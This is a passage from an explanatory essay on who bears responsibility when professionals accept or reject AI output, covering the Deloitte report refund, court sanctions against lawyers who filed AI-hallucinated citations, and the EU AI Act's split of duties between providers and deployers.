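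Real jurors would hear experts argue for days and then have to persuade each other, so these percentages are a poor guide to how many radiologists would lose in court. The evidence also doesn't show how blame affects decisions, because the jury studies didn't observe what doctors do in response to blame and the bail studies didn't measure blame. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, argues that radiologists have reason to order unnecessary follow-up tests because disagreeing with AI has become too risky. That is plausible, but neither study measured how many tests radiologists order.

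### Professionals who signed what AI wrote

Several professionals have recently had to answer for the opposite mistake, accepting AI output they should have rejected. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media to errors in the report, according to Fortune (2025).

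Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, write that the errors in a Deloitte report included three academic references that don't exist and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI in producing the report, and a corrected version left out more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. The government department that commissioned the report told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original A$440,000 value.

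An outsider pointed out errors that neither Deloitte nor the department had corrected before publication. The refund shows that Deloitte was held responsible for them, but not whether someone there had skimmed the footnotes or everyone had assumed that a colleague would read them.

Court records can show more about who checked what, because judges can make lawyers explain themselves under oath. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. According to The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer said he had found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. Repeating the AI review adds little if the software makes the same mistake each time.

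After the court warned the lawyer, he submitted another brief citing an invented case. In February 2026 the judge found that he had acted in bad faith and entered a default judgment, so his client lost. She added that even if she believed everything he said, he would have broken the rules by citing cases he hadn't read.

Sometimes a person checked the AI's first draft but not its corrections. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk noticed invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, then filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were fake or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

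The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court that fined an Oregon lawyer $10,000 after counting at least 15 invented cases. The lawyer said that his office had a policy against using AI for legal research, but that he had left some of the research to staff who used an "unverified search engine", and he hadn't checked the results. The court accepted his account only for setting the penalty, so it isn't an established record of what happened in his office.

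None of these lawyers fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone very well. They could have looked up each case before signing, whereas Main Finance's consultants had no way to see the rules they were enforcing. The judges also punished the lawyers for failing to check the cases, not for agreeing or disagreeing with a machine, and such a penalty gives no one a reason to accept a bad recommendation. The judge in the Flycatcher case said she didn't oppose lawyers' use of AI, and her ruling wouldn't have penalized a lawyer who had read every case and kept the AI's wording.

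Court records can also show that people's accounts of their own work are wrong, which a questionnaire alone would miss. Tricia Lindsay, a New York lawyer, told a court that she manually checks her citations against legal databases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that this was obviously false for the briefs in question, because a manual check would have exposed the invented cases at once.

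The records are much less useful for showing how responsible anyone felt. In a Delaware case, a magistrate judge decided that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. He may have felt that a document with his name on it was his own, or he may have known that judges tend to be kinder to people who don't make excuses, and the record would read the same either way.

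The records also can't show how common the problem is. The Straits Times reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, has collected about 1,600 court documents from 35 countries that contain AI-generated errors. His database depends on what people notice and send him. It leaves out lawyers who used AI and checked every citation, as well as those whose invented cases nobody caught.

### Who has which duties under the EU AI Act

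Courts usually wait until something has gone wrong to ask who should have checked. The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns some of the work in advance. For high-risk systems, which include most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, it distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work.

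Providers must manage the system's risks and the quality of its training data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee and override it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The courier's bank built its own model, so it would have both sets of duties. At Main Finance, most of the provider's duties would fall on the supplier. A consultant is normally neither a provider nor a deployer, because the duties belong to her employer.

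These duties haven't started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment to the Act had postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems like the bank's and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

Once the Act's rules apply, the bank will have to give whoever oversees the model the authority to overrule it. But the Act doesn't specify how the bank should treat that person when an override turns out badly. If the bank investigates only the approvals that end in default, the consultant could be safer refusing the courier, even with full legal authority to lend to him.
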